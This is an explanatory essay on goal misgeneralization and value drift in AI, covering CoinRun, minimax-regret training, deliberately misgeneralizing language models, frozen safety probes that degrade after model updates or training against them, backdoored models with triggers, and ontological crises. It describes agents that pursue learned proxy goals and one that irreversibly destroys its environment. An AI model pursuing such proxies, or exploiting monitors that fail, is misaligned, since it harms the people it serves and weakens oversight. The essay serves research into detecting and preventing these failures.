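A low score in a new situation does not show whether a system pursued the wrong goal or was just less capable. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports on a language-model agent that learned four kinds of simulated household task by reinforcement learning. It succeeded at between 67.9% and 95.5% of those tasks, but at only 58.1% and 36.0% of two kinds it had not trained on. These figures are not evidence that the agent was pursuing a different goal, and it may just have been worse at unfamiliar tasks.

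Developers should respond differently to an incompetent agent and to one with the wrong goal. Better predictions about the world make an incompetent agent more competent. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that the same improvement can do harm if the agent's goal is wrong, because the agent then plans more competently towards that goal. For example, a kitchen robot that has learned to put laptops in the dishwasher will load more of them if its grip improves.

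### The CoinRun experiment

Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which they expanded in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

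The agent still avoided the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It collected the coin only when it happened to run into it, which is not rare because play moves in one direction. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels as a baseline for their own remedy. The trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, while a simple program that only moved and jumped right got it 55.50% of the time. A developer who saw only the 59% might have thought the agent was trying to collect the coin but was mediocre at it. The study scored the game differently from the original experiment, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

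Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. The larger this share, the less often an agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, and even 2% made a large difference. Training could now favor going to the coin over going to the end, because the two no longer always earned the same reward.

The 2022 version also examined the agent's critic, the value function that trains the policy. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's forecast was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's forecast was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent walked through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. The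 policy had learned to go right even though the value function had learned to favour the wall, so anyone who inspected only the value function, even with perfect tools, would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do. The gap between value function and behaviour should be smaller in an agent that plans by consulting its value function, as Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to do, because the forecasts would directly determine its actions.

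In another of their games, the agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sound strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying. It had learned to treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically that even a slight confusion between the two can cause severe misalignment. This can happen when an agent can seldom reach high-reward states but can often reach states that lead towards reward and bring little themselves, which roughly describes collecting keys.

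CoinRun remains the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a version of it to explain the problem to governments. But these experiments used small networks that learned one game from its pixels, and the experimenters designed the training levels to be ambiguous. The results prove that the failure can happen with a correct reward function, but they don't show how often it happens in systems people use.

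### Which goal an agent learns

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so colour mattered more to it than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found mostly the opposite in their own mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve learned one goal, and 96 learned two in sequence. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did, and the X shape of the cross had the most influence. A rule about colour and shape found in one set of agents may therefore not hold in another.

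The agents' choices were still orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held back. In 89.73% of cases, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. During training, these agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so nothing had required their preferences to be consistent. An agent outside its training range may therefore act on stable preferences that nobody deliberately gave it.

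The two-weight robot helps explain why some features end up with more influence than others. In this kind of value function, each lesson changes a weight in proportion to how strongly its feature registers. If the robot's vision registers an object's position twice as strongly as its dirtiness, a dirty dish on the table has a t of 2 and a d of 1. w<sub>t</sub> then grows twice as fast as w<sub>d</sub>, and the weights settle at 4 and 2. Position contributes 8 of the dish's 10 points, so a laptop on the table is also worth 8.

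It also shows why the order of training matters. A robot that had already learned to give any object on the table 10 points would predict the right reward for a dirty dish from the start, so it would have no error to correct and would learn nothing about dirt. Brown and Young saw a similar effect. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, agents valued that feature more, and the new goal's other feature much less, than they would have otherwise. Agents also kept values from the first stage that the second goal did not include. A simple model of this process, with a few hidden variables that change during training, predicted the agents' later choices well. So far, such predictions have been shown to work only in mazes. If they also worked for larger systems, developers could choose a training sequence partly for the goals it would leave behind.

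Language models can show a similar split between training and what lies outside it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that would misgeneralize on purpose. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer quiz questions as either of two characters. Alice answers correctly when a question carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B, while Bob does the reverse. The model's policy is then a mixture:

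$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the question with its label, y is the answer, π<sub>i</sub> is one character's way of answering, and w<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model answers as that character. Both characters had a probability of about 0.5 at first. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of name. The probability of Alice rose to 1. Accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on label B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical. Accuracy on label B fell because training had selected the character that scored best on label A, along with its behavior elsewhere, not because the model had forgotten the answers.

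They saw the same pattern in larger models, with up to 27 billion weights. But they had deliberately put both characters into the models, so the experiment cannot show whether ordinary training creates anything like Alice and Bob.

### What broader training can cover

Training on more varied situations often helps, as moving the coin in two of a hundred levels did. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no reward themselves. Monsters were almost always around in the 25-step training games, so it made sense to collect shields first. In 200-step games, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Another agent, trained on 100-step games that included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

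Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how much variety in training levels is enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can score badly on the intended one. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the other levels, so at most 0.01 on average across all levels. Training is never perfect, and if it accepts policies within 0.01 of the best average score, it may accept this mouse. They prove that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall from the best score that training tolerates.

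Their remedy changes what training minimizes. Regret is the gap between the best possible average score and the score that a policy π gets. An adversary, a second program, picks the mix of levels Λ on which the regret is largest, and the agent trains on that mix:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda) - V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)\Big]$$

V<sup>R</sup>(π; Λ) is the average score of policy π on the mix Λ under the intended goal R. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse no longer benefits from ignoring it. A policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best score on any other mix of the same levels.

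The researchers tested this in three simple maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to succeed in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most advanced method worked in all three games at every share above zero, but it had the unrealistic advantage of a program that computed the best possible score for each level. Without that program, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. It had to estimate the best score from past attempts, and because the agent seldom did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done on them.

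The method can help only where developers can train on situations that distinguish the intended goal from others the system might learn, and where the reward is right in those situations. A kitchen robot can't learn to keep bleach away from toddlers in a simulator without toddlers, however cleverly an adversary searches it. If the programmers add toddlers, they have to score cases they may never have thought about, and a reward function is most likely to be wrong in rare cases.

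Greater variety also does little about the differences that remain between training and use. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model with six kinds of task, and when they trained it on any three, it learned to refuse the other three. They gave a further model tasks marked with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. The researchers had designed these failures too. But the difference in year is real, and no training set can remove it, because developers cannot collect tasks from a year that has not happened.

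An agent can create new situations through its own actions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small simulated world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave the trees alone when there were few of them. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and none could grow back. The agent had a correct reward function and never stopped updating, so continued learning does not protect against a mistake that can't be undone.

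A developer could fix this particular case by adding nearly bare forests to the training. But in general, the situations an agent brings about depend on what it has learned, and training on those situations changes the agent, which changes the situations it brings about next. The regret adversary partly addresses this because it chooses levels in response to the current policy, but it can only choose levels that its simulator can produce. The kitchen robot's programmers would have to predict how people change when they live with it. A family that leaves all the tidying to the robot may forget after a year where the bleach is, and no training home contained a family that had spent a year with this robot.

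### Whether large pretrained models do better

The CoinRun agent could not have learned from its training that people care more about coins than about right-hand walls. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and a user can state the goal in words. Such a model could infer what the family would say if it were given the kitchen robot's training record and told that a laptop was on the table. Koch and colleagues expected larger networks to have an advantage where the intended reward is hard to predict, because larger networks can model that reward better.

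A direct test would give a large pretrained model and a small agent trained from scratch the same ambiguous training, then compare how they behave in situations it didn't cover. The evidence so far is less direct, and it is mixed. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then works out a sum. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled sums with one or three unknowns, as the optimistic view predicts. But when there were no unknowns, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it knew all the values. In this model, size and a written instruction were not enough to override a pattern in ten examples. Gopher is several generations old, and newer models may well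 not make this mistake.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five newer models, including GPT-5, in a learning task where they chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. This is weak evidence against the optimistic view, because choosing one's own goals is a different skill from inferring someone else's. But it does count against assuming that a model trained on human text will pick the goals a human would.

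Language-model agents also work on long tasks, where a small error in the goal can affect many actions before anyone notices. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews possible safeguards and finds little proof that they work on such tasks. One safeguard, the process reward model, scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of just the final answer. The evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step by itself, but an agent with the wrong goal may take a hundred steps that each look fine. Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, makes developers less dependent on narrow rewards, but the experiments that the review cites do not show that it works on long tasks either.

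Even a model that infers the intended goal perfectly may not be motivated to pursue it. The sphere-visiting agent could observe every penalty and still followed the wrong bot, because training had rewarded it for following. Pretraining makes it more likely that a model has a concept of the intended goal, but later training determines whether the model is motivated by that concept or by another one that earned the same reward.

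## When the agent's concepts change

Suppose training has gone well, and the kitchen robot would rather help a hurt child than finish clearing the table. Its value function responds to activity in the robot's world-model, not to the child directly, and the world-model keeps learning. If the pattern of activity that represents "this person is well" changes, a frozen value function may respond more weakly to the new pattern, or start responding to something else.

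### A fixed value and a moving concept

We can picture a neural network's activations as a point in a space with many dimensions. The network often represents a concept as a direction in that space, so that the further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept applies. Let u be the robot's direction for "this person is well", and let w be the direction that its frozen value readout responds to. If both have length 1, the readout's response to a person who is well is

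$$w \cdot u = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between them. When the programmers froze the readout, the two directions coincided and the response was 1. As the robot learns about toddlers, allergies and new appliances, u moves. At 60° the response is 0.5, and at 90° it is 0. Meanwhile w still points somewhere. If the direction for "the table is tidy" has moved to where u used to be, the readout now responds fully to a tidy table.

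The robot's predictions need not get any worse while this happens. Some parts of the network use the concept to make predictions, such as that a hurt child will cry, and those parts learn too. Let h be the activations and v the weights that turn them into a prediction. If learning applies the same rotation R to both, then

$$(Rv)\cdot(Rh) = v\cdot h$$

and every prediction is the same as before. The world-model learns from its prediction errors, so nothing pushes the concept back to its old direction. Only w stays behind. The robot would foresee the child's tears as accurately as ever but give them half the weight.

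Halving the readout's response can change what the robot does. Suppose helping the child is worth 10 times the response, and clearing the table on time is worth 6. At 0° the response is 1, so helping is worth 10 and the robot helps the child. At 60° the response is 0.5, so helping is worth only 5 and the robot clears the table. The switch comes at about 53°, where the response, which is the cosine of the angle, falls to 0.6.

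Byrnes worries that a frozen thought assessor in a brain-like AGI might end up pointing at something completely random. He suggests the AGI may have to go back to labelled examples occasionally, which would mean restarting some of the learning the programmers had switched off.

### Frozen probes on changing language models

The closest measurements come from probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a language model's activations to detect, for instance, harmful requests. A linear probe is a weight vector like w. If a developer updates the model but keeps the old probe, the probe's weights stay fixed while the network changes. The comparison with values is imperfect because a probe monitors the model but does not steer it.

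Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 samples from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes still sorted prompts about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

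For the reasoning models, the cosine rule predicts that a probe will keep 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. The robot example assumes that w and u start out identical, whereas a trained probe's weights usually point slightly away from the concept. The concept can then rotate around w without moving further from it. Tsatsos thinks part of the rotation may have been of this kind, though he calls the pattern exploratory, and the chat models did not consistently show it. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the training seems to have shifted the representation generally.

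*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage. Duan froze probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, reduced a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In about 14% of fine-tuning cases, it left the AUC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. Some concepts were much more fragile than others. Across all updates, probes for private information had large drops 57% of the time, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them.

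That reliable probe used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos also trained his probes on XSTest, which may partly explain why they kept working. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one 7-billion-weight model on only 256 examples of refusals lowered the performance of ordinary XSTest probes by 8.1 points. Evidently, neither the amount of training nor the angle of rotation reliably predicts how much a readout will degrade, so developers have to test the readout itself.

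The failures were mostly repairable. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had moved the concepts without destroying them. He also realigned the new activations with the old ones without any new labels, which repaired all 111 failures he tried it on. *Relative Representations* instead describes each activation by how close it is to the activations for a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors. These distances stay the same if the whole space rotates. Probes built this way lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average on the 7-billion-weight model.

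These results are somewhat too reassuring as evidence about values, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update halved every score, the AUC would not change, but the kitchen robot would start putting the table before the child. Absolute scores do shift. Tsatsos's probes, at their default threshold, wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies such thresholds and finds that, for the same amount of training, fine-tuning for safety moves them more than general fine-tuning. This is a problem because developers are most likely to rely on a safety probe just after they have trained a model to be safer. Not every update does this much damage, though. When one Qwen base model became a chat model, the false alarm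 rate at the frozen threshold stayed within a factor of two.

The concept is also likely to shift if training rewards a model for satisfying the readout. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes to train models out of harmful or dishonest behaviour. It warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the behaviour continues, so it also tries updating the probe after each change to the model. A brain-like AGI whose world-model learned only from prediction errors would not face this pressure directly, but its values could still affect which concepts it learned if they determined what it paid attention to.

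### de Blanc's method for carrying a goal across

After a rotation, the concept is still in the network and can be found. An ontological crisis is harder to repair, because the new world-model may contain nothing that matches the old concept. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum world-model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it can't tell which states to prefer.

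One solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about physics. de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build an agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on its inputs may tamper with them. He prefers to keep a goal about the world and translate it into the agent's new concepts.

His method applies to two finite models, an old one O₀ and a new one O₁, which must have the same actions and observations. Each model has a list of states that the agent can't observe directly. At every step, the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A contains the probability of each observation given the new state.

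He then looks for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A second map, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes from old states to new ones. With good maps, either model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the present state into old terms, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts by itself. The models should also agree about what the agent will observe. He chooses the pair of maps that minimizes the total disagreement:

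$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of each matrix. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. (The printed formula has a slip in the two terms about observations, which appear here as his text describes them.) Once φ is known, the utility of a new state s is the average utility of the old states it translates into:

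$$U_1(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U_0(o)$$

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program began with random maps between the old and new corridors and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle cell about half with the old second cell and half with the old third. The rightmost cell therefore has a utility of 1 and the others 0, as one would hope.

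He observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of most cells, but by his numbers the new middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time. The loss does no harm here because the agent doesn't care about the middle. If it had valued the four old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The two end steps would then be worth twice as much as the two middle ones, although the agent used to value every step equally. Nothing in the criterion favours an even scale over this one.

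de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if they are continuous. The method also starts from a model that programmers understand and have attached a goal to by hand. They could then translate the goal into every model in some planned family before switching the agent on. A brain-like AGI would learn its first world-model as well as its later ones, so its programmers would have no such starting point.

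Even a perfect translation may preserve too much of the old utility function. Once the kitchen robot learns about bacteria, it can divide the worktops it used to call clean into safe and contaminated ones. Both look the same to its camera, so the terms about observations push both towards the old "clean". The robot would then value a contaminated worktop about as highly as a safe one. The family wanted clean worktops partly for their health, but the old utility function did not include that reason.

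### The diamond maximizer

Even a goal defined by exact physics may not survive every change of world-model. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to design an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given an unphysically large computer. He chose diamond because its definition seems clear. Arbital defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, and the agent's utility increases with the time that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four others.

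Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes builders who want an agent to make diamonds and who know about atoms but not nuclei. They represent each carbon atom by the number 6 and program the agent to count objects of type 6 bound to four other objects of type 6. The agent considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, but then sees experimental results from nuclear and quantum physics. A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and at the time of writing nobody had proposed a formula for it.

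This agent can't take that step, because none of its hypotheses contain protons. In the simplest atomic universe that fits the evidence, an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the universe outside that imaginary computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in our universe.

Rebinding would also involve deciding what to value. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds, and the original goal doesn't settle whether it counts. Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some of the parts and abilities of a human brain but not others. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of those parts implicitly decides how much chimpanzees count.

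An agent's concepts are more likely to change because it finds a more efficient representation than because it discovers new physics. A realistic agent would use several levels of description, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new particles, and the old rule for counting diamonds would then fail in much the same way as the robot's frozen readout.

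Arbital suggests limiting the agent to world-models with a known format, so that a program could search each new model for the structure of diamond. The program might instead look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If several candidates fit, the agent could ask its programmers, but it would then need a lasting concept of "programmer". If it had defined programmers as made of carbon atoms and now believed only in quantum fields, it might be unable to find any.

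A critic in the comments thinks the whole problem is an artefact of the toy example. He argues that the method that first taught the agent what a programmer is can teach it again under the new physics, and that its beliefs about programmers would probably adjust automatically. He says the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently made the same objection. The objection is strong against agents with hand-written definitions, which few people expect anyone to build, but weaker against an agent with frozen values. Such an agent may update its concept of a programmer while its value stays attached to the old version.

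### Values that refer to things people only infer

People's own values have the same weakness, which matters to anyone who wants an AI to learn them. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth models a person as an agent that maximizes the expected value of u(X). X stands for the latent variables in the person's world-model, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which the person infers and never observes directly. People want others, including strangers they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. But u makes sense only inside the person's world-model. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

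If the AI uses the person's world-model, it will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but the things the person cares about may not appear in a better model. Asking people what they prefer doesn't solve this problem. An AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds to rank may learn that they dislike news reports of massacres, and so favour worlds in which massacres go unreported. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, an action may not fit their world-model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's.

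Wentworth wanted a general account of which things in the world, if any, a model's variables refer to. A commenter who had worked on the same problem earlier replied that outsiders should not impose one. People have often cared about something that turned out not to exist, he argued, and the AI should learn how they would want to handle such cases on reflection. He added that translating values correctly would not be enough, because if an AI believed that the moon was made of blue cheese, people would have good reason to distrust its plans even if it understood their values perfectly. Wentworth found this persuasive and moved towards the view that a solution must specify when a person defers to the AI's model, and how to translate between that model and the person's own when they do.

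### Whether different learners find the same concepts

Wentworth is optimistic mainly because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world favours certain concepts, so very different learners will converge on them. A natural concept summarizes information that turns up in many places. If it is bright outside someone's house, it is almost certainly bright outside their office too, and "daytime" names what those measurements share. Examining one tree tells you something about other trees, so even an alien with a radically different world-model could notice the pattern. If the hypothesis is true of the concepts people care about, an agent that replaces its world-model should find most of them again in the new one.

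The evidence from language models is indirect. Tsatsos reviews several studies of whether tools built on a base model still work on its chat version. Kissane and colleagues tested a dictionary of features, each meant to represent an interpretable concept. On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary made for the chat model itself. On Gemma v1 2B, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues found that features usually stayed relevant after chat training but became active in different patterns. When a base model's tools work on its chat version, this mainly shows that concepts can survive further training, because the chat model began as a copy of the base model and the two did not learn their concepts independently.

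A better test would compare models trained separately. MacDiarmid and colleagues built models that misbehave when they see a trigger, and found a direction in the activations that revealed when the models would misbehave. The direction also worked on other models made from the same base model, but not on models made from a different one. This doesn't rule out convergence, because two networks can represent the same concept in different directions, much as two maps of one town can put north in different places. *Relative Representations* removes that difference by describing each example by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of anchor examples. If probes built on these similarities work across independently trained models, those models must arrange at least some examples similarly.

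Similar concepts may still not be the ones people want. Tsatsos's probes stayed accurate through large rotations, but they also flagged about a third of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. A concept like that could be a bad basis for a value even if it were stable and common to many networks.

Byrnes and Wentworth have debated whether an advanced AI's concepts would remain understandable to people. Byrnes expects a capable AGI to invent concepts that people can't follow, including concepts of things that don't exist yet but that it could build. To judge a plan for a radically new technology, it would have to apply its values to the future that the plan would create, so a definition of "corrigibility" that worked only in today's world would not be enough. Wentworth replies that the new concepts would be of the same kind as human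 ones. Someone from an isolated desert tribe may have no concept of snow, but could understand it on seeing some. He therefore thinks that modelling how people would think about the new concepts and value them should be conceptually straightforward for an AI.

Byrnes tests this with the example of an em, a human mind running as software. If someone asked him for the first time whether he cared about the welfare of ems, he would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts triggered his innate feelings of concern. An AGI with human-like drives could do the same, but anyone who could build one would arguably have solved the problem already. Wentworth thinks the AI only needs to model this process well enough to predict the answer. He expects, without much confidence, that whatever generates human values is separable from the rest of human reasoning.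 This separation would matter because people also make mistakes about facts. For example, someone who designs a cheap fusion generator for their garage may never ask whether others could turn it into a bomb. Wentworth wants an AI whose ability to notice such problems grows with its ability to create them.

Byrnes doubts the separation because deciding whether to care about ems seems to him much like making sense of any other confusing subject. The part that models human values would then be close to a complete human-like AGI inside a larger one. The outer AGI would be unnecessary if the inner one never had bad motives, and might not notice if it did. The snow example supports Wentworth in part, since it shows that people can learn new concepts, but people could understand exactly what an em is and still disagree about whether to care about it.

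### Proving what a world-model's parts mean

If developers could prove that some part of a world-model meant "honesty", they could check after every change whether the agent's values still referred to it. Byrnes thinks they probably can't prove this. He expects the world-model to be an enormous, unlabeled learned structure that changes as the agent learns and as it imagines futures unlike anything it has seen. He still considers two ways developers might manage such a proof.

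Developers might describe the world in an unambiguous language, translate the agent's world-model into it and prove theorems about what the agent is trying to do. Byrnes at first thought Wentworth planned to do this with a language of objects in three-dimensional space, and objected that such a language could hardly express "honesty", "solar cell efficiency" or even "daytime". Wentworth accepted most of the description but not the part about space, since the information that makes up "daytime" is spread over many places. He also pointed out that people might not need to define everything. If corrigibility is a natural concept, defining it might be much of what they need.

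Alternatively, developers could match the AGI's world-model against one that people can read, such as Cyc, a database with hundreds of thousands of human-labelled concepts. Byrnes expects at best a fuzzy match, with several concepts on one side corresponding to several on the other and gaps in both. He doesn't see how to get a rigorous proof from such a match. He has a little hope because computers can learn to translate between two languages without translated examples, apparently by matching their internal structures. De Blanc's criterion uses the same idea to match his two small corridors.

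Another researcher, in the comments, would avoid the matching problem by forcing the AI to use a fixed description of the world as objects in three-dimensional space from the start. The programmers could then refer to a solar panel directly and specify exactly how much power it should produce in standard sunlight. An AI that wanted people to be happy would not confuse them with pictures of happy people. But he doubts that anyone could define honesty exactly in these terms, and he expects the AI would not count ems as people unless its programmers told it to.

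## Extending a learned concept to new cases

An AI could know exactly how an em (an emulated human brain) works and still not know whether to treat it as a person. Its trainers taught it the concept "person" with examples of biological humans, and those examples don't settle the question. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wants AI systems to extend such concepts to new cases in ways that people would accept.

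### Four definitions

Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman use four terms for the problem and its solution:

- Model splintering happens when the features and concepts of one world-model stop working in the next.
- Value splintering happens when model splintering makes a value function, reward function, goal or preference invalid.
- Concept extrapolation is the remedy for model splintering. The agent works out what an old feature or concept should mean in its new world-model.
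- Value extrapolation is the same remedy applied to a value, such as a preference or an agent's goal.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. The definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together. Once surgeons could transplant hearts, a patient's heart could stop without the other two following, and a police AI that kept the old definition would arrest the surgeons for the "deaths" they caused. People extended the concept, so that "death" now generally means brain death. If doctors learn to rebuild brains, people will have to extend it again. An AI built to prevent deaths would have to extend its goal each time.

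Franklin and colleagues claim that every concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features, so any such concept can splinter. Splintering overlaps with distribution shift, but a concept can also splinter while the agent's surroundings stay the same, as "clean" does when the kitchen robot learns about bacteria.

An AI can drop a concept it uses only for prediction if its new world-model predicts just as well without it. Physicists gave up the ether, for example, and carried the useful results of the old physics into a new framework. But an AI that wants to prevent human suffering can't drop "suffering" for that reason. Something in the new model has to take over the concept's role. Armstrong's *Value generalisation 2: the missing hole in AIs' abilities* (2026) identifies this as the main difference between extending facts and extending values. An AI can test a factual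 concept by making predictions with it, but no experiment can show that it has extended a value correctly.

### Models, features and rewards

Armstrong set out a formal version of the problem in 2020. *Technical model refinement formalism*, an early post that a later one has mostly superseded, defines a model as

$$M = (F, E, Q)$$

F is a set of features, E is a set of environments, and Q is a probability distribution that expresses which combinations of features the agent expects. For the kitchen robot in the home with the laptop, the two features that matter are whether an object is a dirty dish and whether it is on the table. In the training homes, an object had both features or neither, so Q gives the mixed combinations a probability of zero. The laptop forces the robot to replace Q with a new distribution that allows them. The old reward function has nothing to say about the mixed cases,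 and at least two rules fit everything it did cover:

| Object | Dirty dish? | On the table? | Reward in training | "Load dirty dishes" | "Load what is on the table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty plate on the table | yes | yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean pan in a cupboard | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty mug on the sofa | yes | no | never occurred | 10 | 0 |
| Laptop on the table | no | yes | never occurred | 0 | 10 |

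More generally, an extended reward function R* fits the training if

$$R^*(e) = R(e) \quad \text{for every } e \text{ with } Q(e) > 0$$

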